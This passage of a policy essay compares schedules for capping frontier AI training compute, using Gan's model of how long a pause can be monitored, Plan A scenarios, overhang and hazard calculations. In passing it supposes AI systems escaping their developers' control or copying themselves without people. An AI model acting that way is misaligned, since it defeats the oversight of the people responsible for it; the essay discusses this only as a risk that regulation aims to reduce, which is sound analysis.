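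The delays began midway through the schedule. In 2003 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention moved the US deadline for destroying 45 percent of its stockpile to December 2007, eight months after the original deadline for destroying all of it. No one had yet formally asked to extend the final deadline, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Unable to Meet CWC 2012 Deadline* points out that this change in effect extended it too.

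Both big powers struggled with rising costs and complicated policy disputes, and Russia was short of money, but neither had turned against the treaty. By April 2006 Russia had destroyed less than 3 percent of its 40,000 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association. In December 2011 the member states noted the three countries' "unequivocal commitment" to their obligations, and the treaty survived the missed deadline.

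A delay like this matters less for chemical weapons than it would for AI. A shell that sits in a guarded store for ten extra years does no new harm, whereas delaying a compute cut by a year would let companies train more models above the intended limit. Stopping large training runs also requires no construction, while destroying nerve agent requires specially built plants. Some other parts of a compute agreement would involve construction, as the chemical schedule does, such as moving chips to declared sites and fitting monitoring equipment. If the treaty made each cut in the cap conditional on that work, any delay in the work would delay the cut. Setting separate dates for the cuts and the work would avoid this.

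Reopening a schedule can also make it stricter. Governments brought the CFC phase-out forward twice as substitutes made it affordable. A compute cap, by contrast, would probably become more expensive to keep, since better chips and methods would raise the value of the runs it forbids. Companies would then know when each cut was due and could lobby against it beforehand.

### Gan's agreement clock

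Restarting in response to cheating works only if it happens in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a five-step model to calculate how much time two rival countries would have during a joint pause in frontier AI development, and finds that this time shrinks.

In Gan's model, one country is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning from what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month and initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. After the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so its progress slows as the gap narrows. In the simplest version, with constant research speed, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion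 to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Gan calibrates the full model to match the AI Futures Project's earlier estimate of about 12 months.

During the pause, both countries stop research that makes models more capable and continue their safety research, so the gap stays the same. They keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. With the diminishing returns described earlier, this doubles research speed every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore takes less time to overtake the paused leader.

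Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out of the pause and its rival does not respond, and 0.6 if the reverse happens. Gan derives these figures from assumed values for survival and for control over AI, an assumed cost of development, and a chance of catastrophe of 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does, and 40 percent if both do.

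A country caught cheating in time gets only the value of a race, 1.0. Cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2, and complying is worth about 2.5. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more monitoring this takes. If the follower needs w months to catch up, monitoring must produce at least 0.383/w findings a month on average while someone is cheating.

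Each country will agree to pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, because that is what it gains from a pause compared with a race (2.5 minus 1.0). At the price Gan assumes, this buys at most 0.056 findings a month, which is enough to deter violations only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up.

The table shows how these pieces combine. Cooperation is "supportable" when both countries would rather pay for enough monitoring than race.

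| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) | Supportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | no |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, at which point cooperation can no longer be supported. This happens without any visible change. The leader is still as far ahead as when the pause began, and both countries may have kept every promise.

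Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower keeps pace by its own research alone | never |
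| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Shared safety research extends the agreement because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, it reduces the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries become willing to pay more for monitoring. The figure for cheaper monitoring stops at month 31.8 because, after that point, the 36-month pause would end before a cheating country could catch up.

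### How far the clock applies to a schedule of cuts

The dates depend heavily on the payoffs, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. In the scenario behind the model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses that scenario's risks instead of the assumed ones, the leader would rather stay paused than race, even after catching a cheat. The threat to restart is then not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If racing carries a 28 percent risk instead, the agreement fails almost immediately because a pause is worth less. The model also assumes that overtaking the leader for a while is valuable in itself. In the main example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the most advanced level first.

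The finding that response time shrinks is more robust. It holds in every variant Gan tries and follows from two plausible assumptions, that chips keep accumulating and that more chips speed up research.

The model's standard for deterrence is also weaker than safety requires. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for.

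The phase-down in the earlier worked example reaches its final cap in month 24. If its limits had the same effect as a full pause from the first day, cooperation would end five months before the final cut in Gan's main example, or six weeks after it with shared safety research. But companies under a phase-down would continue to train below the limit and improve their methods, so Gan's model of a full pause cannot be used to predict when cooperation would end.

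A simpler calculation also shows that the later a schedule ends, the less time inspectors have to notice that someone has ignored its last step. The developer with 100,000 chips needs about seven and a half months for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If its fleet doubles every six months, and a cap on training runs would not slow that growth, it could do the same run in two weeks by month 24.

Ending the schedule early does not solve the problem, because the final cap has to hold afterwards and the fleets would still be growing. Inspectors would have to detect violations faster every year. In Gan's example, a standard allows 12 months for detection, which is enough at the start. If a country began cheating in month 12 and inspectors detected it ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the country would already have caught up after 8.6 months.

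In the model, a limit on new chips would do more to make a cap last than moving the final step earlier or later, because the response time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Cheaper monitoring would also help, and this is the best argument for a gradual phase-down. If inspection costs halved while the early steps were in force, the agreement would last about a year longer in Gan's example. Governments that chose a phase-down would be betting that inspection costs fall faster than chips accumulate.

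### Plan A's timetable

*AI 2040: Plan A* introduces its restrictions in almost the opposite way to a phase-down. The United States and China make a deal in 2029. They declare their compute and temporarily stop all new training, then negotiate for a long time (*A short summary of AI 2040*). Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. They pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and continue to superintelligence in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. Larsen, one of the plan's authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

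Its authors limited the plan's length because they expect agreements to fail. They cite the START treaties, which fell apart after about thirty years, and Astral Codex Ten adds the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two. The AI Futures Project estimates about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years.

That estimate gives a rough measure of the risk of delaying the final step of a phase-down. If the risk were constant, it would be about 7 percent a year. A two-year schedule would have a 13 percent chance of failing before its last cut, and a five-year schedule a 29 percent chance. A schedule of nearly eleven years, like the original one for CFCs, would be more likely than not to fail before its last cut. The risk is unlikely to be constant, though. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the plan, predicts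 that the deal will become more stable once reliable lie detection makes cheating harder. Most of the risk would then fall in the early years, when a phase-down is still incomplete.

A collapse of the agreement also becomes more dangerous over time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that under the plan the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the agreement holds back software progress. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could use all those chips at once. A cap on training runs would have the same weakness, the overhang described at the beginning.

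If the deal ends, Plan A would have both countries destroy the chips they have added since it began. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where neither could defend them against the other, so each would rather destroy its chips than lose them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also mentions kill switches that the rival controls. No country has tried anything like this, and the review in *Plan A by AI 2040* could not settle how much stability it would add. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms, which would be easier to enforce and would also slow Gan's clock.

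### What governments could not undo

When a step is delayed, the damage depends on what happens before governments recover. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is.

| How hard it is to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | better algorithms; new approaches that need far less training compute; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI systems that can run and copy themselves without people |
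| Difficult | losing track of existing chips or of new production; training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | tricks that defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspectors; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Most of what happened to the arms treaties would fall in the last row. Governments that refuse inspectors or miss a date can change their minds, and in a phase-down the others can delay their own next step until that happens. But the delay may allow something in the first row to happen. A dangerous model is the clearest case, because nobody can yet prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes a cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and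 fit on an ordinary portable drive.

Governments could plan around this if they knew which training run would first produce such a model, since they could lower the cap below that run's compute in time. Barnett argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and perhaps not until after passing it. This weakens the case for a mild first step, because regulators would have to set the first cap without knowing whether it was low enough.

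Barnett recommends that governments find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy hardware, so that most chips stay in a few large data centres. Governments would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated and begin exchanging information with China. None of these measures would limit training. They could all start before anyone agreed on a cap, and they would shorten the period in which a sudden cutoff was hard to enforce.

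## Safety lost under four schedules

If governments had already located most chips, they could enforce a sudden cutoff almost as soon as they announced it, which would weaken the main practical reason for lowering the cap in steps. Whether steps would still be worthwhile depends partly on how much dangerous training they allow in the meantime. The estimates below are for the developer in the earlier worked example, whose 100,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of training a month. They are upper limits because, as before, the developer puts every chip into training and buys no more.

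All four schedules end with a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The delayed cutoff takes effect at month 12. The phase-down imposes a cap of 10^26 FLOP at month 6 and 10^25 at month 24. The last schedule makes the same two cuts and also freezes training at 5 × 10^26 FLOP on the first day, on the assumption that the largest completed run was the size of Grok 4's.

| Schedule | Largest new run above the final cap (FLOP) | Total compute in runs above the final cap (FLOP) | Months until the final cap |
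|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cutoff | none | none | 0 |
| Delayed cutoff | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 12 |
| Phase-down | 7.9 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 24 |
| Freeze followed by cuts | 5 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 24 |

The immediate cutoff does best in every column, so the case for any other schedule has to rest on factors the table leaves out. Compared with the delayed cutoff, the phase-down halves the largest run but doubles the total, because it allows another eighteen months of runs at 10^26 FLOP. Adding a freeze reduces only the largest run, and only if it is set low enough. A freeze at the size of GPT-6 Astra's run, nearly 10^27 FLOP, would not restrain this developer, which could reach only 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP before the first cut.

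### One very strong model or many strong ones

If the danger comes from the single most capable model, for example because one system escaping control is enough to cause a catastrophe, the safety lost depends on the largest run, and the delayed cutoff is the worst of the four schedules. But if every strong model adds its own risk, because its weights could be stolen or it could be misused, the safety lost depends on the total across runs, and the delayed cutoff is twice as good as either stepped schedule.

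The truth is probably between these cases. One way to model this is to assume that each run's danger grows with its compute raised to some power, then add up the danger of all the runs. At a power of 1 only total compute matters, and at a very high power only the largest run does. The delayed cutoff and the phase-down are equally dangerous at a power of about 1.33, where a run ten times as large is about 21 times as dangerous. Above that ratio the phase-down is safer, and below it the delayed cutoff is. With the freeze, the break-even ratio is about 20. Nobody has measured the true ratio, and the calculation treats runs at or below the final cap as harmless.

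These figures also make the phase-down look better than it is, because they leave out improvements in training methods, which make runs under the 10^26 limit more capable. If methods improve threefold a year, the last run under the limit before month 24 roughly matches the largest run of the first rush, so by then the freeze makes little difference to the best model available. If they improve more than about 4.3-fold a year, that last run beats anything the developer could train under the delayed cutoff. At tenfold a year, the best guess in Anson Ho's overview for Epoch AI, it has more than three times the effective compute. The delayed cutoff then looks safer on both measures, although the strongest model comes a year later under the phase-down, which leaves more time to prepare for it. A limit below 10^26, or one that fell every few months, would remove most of this problem.

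### The danger of using a model and the danger of training one

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan separates two sources of danger, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up month by month, since a model that operates for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in capability, however fast or slowly the gain comes. The hazard at any moment is:

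hazard = (h + k × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both hazards.

Under the four schedules, step hazard depends mostly on the largest run, because that run moves the frontier furthest. Later runs of 10^26 FLOP add little until better methods make their models more capable than the one from the rush. State hazard depends on how long models stay in use, which total compute indicates only roughly. With grandfathering, a model trained before the cap keeps adding state hazard after the cap takes effect. Over the five years after the announcement, the largest model would be in use for 48 months under the delayed cutoff and 54 months under the phase-down. Counting only those two models, the phase-down has the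 lower state hazard if halving the size of the run reduces the monthly danger by more than a ninth, but its 10^26 FLOP models would add to the danger.

In this model, a slowdown that yields no safety progress can raise the risk of catastrophe, because dangerous systems stay in use longer at each level of capability. Gan's scenario covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project. Rules that limit research compute enough to stretch the period to 30 months raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. Gan also notes much lower estimates, including 25 percent from a forecasting group and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers, though these cover different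 events and periods.

### Hurried safety work

The table counts chips used for training, but those chips could also be used for safety research. Gan assumes that half of a lab's usual progress on safety needs dedicated compute, while the other half does not, because staff learn from the models already in use. A developer that put every chip into a twelve-month rush would therefore lose the equivalent of six months' safety research. In Gan's scenario, a month of normal safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so this loss would leave that hazard about two thirds higher than otherwise. A six-month rush would leave it about 30 percent higher. However, the table's total for the phase-down assumes that the developer keeps every chip on training for the full two years, so it would lose twelve months of safety research.

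An immediate cutoff does not by itself keep safety research from slowing. If a developer gives all its chips to customers after the cutoff, its safety research runs at half the usual speed. If it moves its capability research chips to safety instead, that work goes 2.16 times as fast. Doubling the speed of safety research might reduce the danger more than choosing one schedule over another, but none of the four schedules requires it.

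Such a requirement would be hard to police, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of research done with the compute they reserve for safety. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would be giving that research to its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with about 5 percent of compute, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise the share once the rule seemed to work.

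### Which months are worth having

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that even if AI systems do most of the safety work, they need time at each stage of development to make the next stage safe. People disagree about which stage most needs the extra time.

In Gan's model, a month's pause adds m to the stock of safety knowledge, which removes about a fraction m of all the hazard still to come, A. The pause also adds a month of state hazard, w, from the current model, so it reduces risk if m × A is greater than w. At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause cuts the total hazard by 0.117, or about 8 percent. The reduction shrinks as the models in use become more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead, and it reaches zero around month 16 of 18.

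The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view. It cares most about slowing down late, when moving too fast is riskier and stronger AI systems can help with safety work. Gan tests a version of this by assuming that the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and that half of what researchers learn early on is useless by the end. A twelve-month pause then works best if it begins at month 9.2, leaving a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent if it begins at once. If only one of the two assumptions holds, the best time to start is within about the first two months. If neither holds, a pause that begins at once leaves a 15 percent chance. So in this scenario, stopping too early adds little risk. The result depends on developers using the pause for safety research, which a limit on training alone does not ensure.

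Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, describes a "critical window", the range of capabilities just before the dangerous ones, where preparation achieves the most. For an AI that might escape control, researchers in this window can study systems close to the dangerous kind and get useful help from them. A slowdown is worth having if it lengthens the time the world spends in the window. A six-month pause before the window only delays entry, and the world then crosses it just as fast, or perhaps faster if developers have saved up better chips and methods in the meantime.

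A rough calculation shows how much a compute cap can lengthen the window. Suppose the window spans a tenfold range of effective compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved threefold a year, developers would cross it in about 10 months. If a cap let training compute grow only 50% a year, they would need about 18 months. Under a fixed cap they would need about 25 months, because better methods would still increase effective compute.

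Calero therefore wants the main limit to cover all the compute a company uses for research, because most improvements in methods come from that compute and the final training run takes only about a tenth of it, according to an estimate for one company in one year. A cap on single training runs would be a backstop to keep a company from putting its whole research allowance into one enormous model. His example for training compute alone is a cap that rises slowly throughout the critical window and that regulators can adjust as evidence comes in.

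None of the four schedules raises the cap over time. An immediate cutoff at 10^25 FLOP might stop development before the window opens, giving researchers plenty of time but less informative models. The delayed cutoff would push developers towards the window as fast as their chips allowed and then stop them. If they stopped inside it, researchers could study the grandfathered models for years, which is close to what Calero wants. If they rushed past it, the cap would come too late. Calero argues against a pause with a fixed date because nobody knows in advance where the window lies. That uncertainty seems an even stronger reason not to announce a deadline that encourages everyone to train the largest model they can.

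### When overhang matters

The most common objection to a strict early cap is the overhang that builds up under it. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, argues that a cap leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. If governments keep the cap in place and enforce it, what developers could have done without it doesn't matter.

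The post describes two extremes for the second condition. Developers might jump straight to the level they would have reached without the cap, or they might resume growing at the old rate from where they stopped. The actual outcome is probably in between. A full catch-up is less likely because a very large run goes better if the developer has done a slightly smaller one first, and because a capped industry earns less, attracts less investment and has weaker AI tools for its research.

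The worked example gives an upper limit on the jump in effective training compute if each schedule collapses. Suppose that governments abandon the cap at month 24, methods have improved threefold a year, and the developer immediately puts all its chips into a six-month run. That run would be worth about 7.1 × 10^27 FLOP at the efficiency of the announcement date. After an immediate cutoff, the best existing model would still be the one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the jump would be about 14-fold. It would be about eightfold after either stepped schedule and 4.5-fold after the delayed cutoff. The immediate cutoff prevents the most training, so it leaves the largest jump if it collapses. The jumps are smaller under the other schedules only because developers have already trained stronger models.

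An AI Impacts post lists several ways a cap could end suddenly. The government might let it lapse on a set expiry date, a court might strike it down, or a rival's progress might frighten politicians into repealing it. The post advises policymakers to decide beforehand what follows a ceiling, and suggests raising it gradually. That would work for any of the four schedules, since a cap cut suddenly to 10^25 FLOP could still rise slowly afterwards.

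Calero gives another reason to worry about overhang, even if the cap survives. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to break the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. But he says overhang may grow more slowly in a long slowdown than in a short one. If slower progress reduced demand for chips for five years, manufacturers would have less money and experience to improve them.

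### What users give up

During a rush, the developer takes chips away from its customers, for up to a year under the delayed cutoff and six months under the phase-down, but customers can use a stronger model afterwards. Under an immediate cutoff, customers keep today's models, probably with more chips to run them, but wait longer for better ones.

Gan estimates what customers lose when a lab spends up to a year on safety research and then continues at its old pace. Under the strictest version, they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and everything in the first two. Among versions that meet Gan's limits on risk and delay, the smallest loss is 4.1 percent over five years and about half in the first two. The five-year losses are small because Gan assumes that development later catches up with the capability of the full-speed path. If a final cap stayed in place, development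 would not catch up, so the loss would probably grow each year, though more slowly if better methods kept improving the permitted models.

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would stop large training runs immediately. They concede that it would mean giving up useful capabilities and the American lead in AI, and that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also accept that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more.

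### The case for stopping at once

Scher and colleagues think these drawbacks are justified because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They also expect a halt to become harder with every year of delay. AI may speed up its own development, chips will spread, and the few companies that now control the supply of advanced chips may lose that control.

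Calero lists conditions under which a full pause would be better than a slowdown, and they largely match these beliefs. Harm might jump suddenly at some level of capability, or there might be no reliable warning signs before it. Researchers might learn little more from stronger models than from current ones, or need so long to prepare that only a complete stop would give them enough time. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether warning signs will come before the danger and whether the best safety research needs stronger models than today's. If warnings come late, a phase-down allows its largest runs when they are most dangerous.

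Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about when governments should begin slowing AI development. They are confident that governments should slow it sharply once AI can do nearly all software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think a sharp slowdown today would clearly be good, and others think it would be neutral or slightly good.

*AI 2040*, the project's Plan A scenario, has six named authors. One of them has given personal estimates of the chance of a great future under three policies:

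| Policy | Estimated chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A well-run ten-year slowdown like the one in the scenario | 95 percent |
| A ten-year uniform slowdown under harsh compute caps, with no exceptions for safety research | 50 percent |
| No slowdown | 20 percent |

These are one person's judgements, not model results, and the author co-wrote the plan and so is likely to rate it highly, but the reasoning is still useful. The author thinks a slowdown reduces risk mainly by letting people do a lot of relevant safety work and use safer but less efficient methods. A slowdown that began too early or was badly run could use up political support, reduce a lead over less careful rivals and leave the world with more idle chips. The author still thinks a crude slowdown would probably be better than none.

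All four schedules resemble the uniform cap in this list because none of them addresses safety research. If the estimates are even roughly right, how developers use the time may matter more than whether the cap falls in one step or two. The estimates undermine the case for an immediate cutoff only if stopping early makes a well-run slowdown harder to achieve later. That could happen if the cap collapsed, but an early cutoff could also give governments time to design a well-run slowdown.

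### Three changes to the example

The ranking in the first table depends on assuming a fixed fleet, prompt enforcement and full grandfathering. The next table changes the first two assumptions. Each cell gives the largest run above the final cap, followed by the total compute in such runs, both in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Assumption | Immediate cutoff | Delayed cutoff | Phase-down | Freeze followed by cuts |
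|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | none | 16 / 16 | 7.9 / 32 | 5 / 32 |
| Chip capacity doubles every six months | none | 34 / 34 | 11 / 170 | 5 / 170 |
| No enforcement before month 6 | 7.9 / 7.9 | 16 / 16 | 7.9 / 32 | 7.9 / 32 |
| No enforcement before month 12 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 32 | 16 / 32 |

Growing capacity makes the differences sharper. The phase-down now cuts the largest run to a third of the delayed cutoff's, but its total is five times as large, because the developer does most of its work late, when it has the most chips. The phase-down is safer only if a tenfold larger run is at least 30 times as dangerous, up from 21 times. A freeze also becomes more valuable, since it holds the largest run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP however many chips arrive. (Sixteen times as many chips after two years is an extreme assumption for a single company, especially one that knows a cap is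 coming.)

Late enforcement weakens only the schedules that rely on early enforcement. If inspectors are not ready for six months, an immediate cutoff works like a cutoff at month 6, and the freeze has no effect. The delayed cutoff and the plain phase-down are unaffected, provided that governments use the notice period to prepare. If the delay is twelve months, the immediate cutoff is no better than the delayed one, though it is never worse in the example, and the stepped schedules still permit twice as much training in total.

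How late enforcement would start is uncertain. Most chips are in large data centres that are hard to hide, and Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast episode about Plan A, report that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one. Governments could also begin with cruder enforcement. *The scramble* describes an emergency in which an American president takes two to four weeks to reach an initial deal with China, which then allows about three months to negotiate a better one. In four weeks, the developer in the example could train a model with about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, far below the assumed frontier. But the AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, so fast enforcement would be very disruptive for users.

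If only one country enforces its limits, the ranking of the schedules may matter less than what its rival does. Gan's model of two competing countries puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent if both race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months, and 27 percent if both do. The leader cannot pause alone for longer than that without being overtaken. If both pause for 24 months, the chance falls to 7 percent. That figure assumes the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone. If the other country's development stays dangerous after that, the chance is 79 percent, almost the same as if both race. In the same model, a rule that slows only the leader, and mostly near the end, raises the worldwide chance to as much as 97 percent, because the rival catches up when both are at their most dangerous.

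Suppose that developers must withdraw every model above the current limit on the day the limit takes effect. A run that finished at month 12 under the delayed cutoff would be worthless, so the developer would train a smaller model early enough to use it before the cutoff. If a model's value is proportional to its compute multiplied by its months of use, the developer should spend half the available time on training. The largest run would be 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP under the delayed cutoff and 3.9 × 10^26 under the phase-down, half as much as before in each case. The freeze would make no difference, because the developer would no longer want to exceed it. All use of models above the final cap would end at month 12 under the delayed cutoff but continue until month 24 under the stepped schedules. The phase-down would therefore still do better on step hazard but might do worse on state hazard.

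Withdrawing a model does not undo the step hazard, because training itself may go wrong and a stored model can return to service if the agreement fails. *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes destroying the weights instead. It would set the limit so that a skilled team starting from permitted models would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, much as the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The post proposes destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, on the judgement that the strongest models already speed up research on their successors too much.

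Destroying those models would also stop other companies from training on their outputs. That gain would be limited because, according to the post, the best openly released models are only six to eight months behind, and governments cannot recall them. If a company trained a model during the notice period and kept it private, destroying the model would remove almost all the reward for racing, provided inspectors could find every copy.
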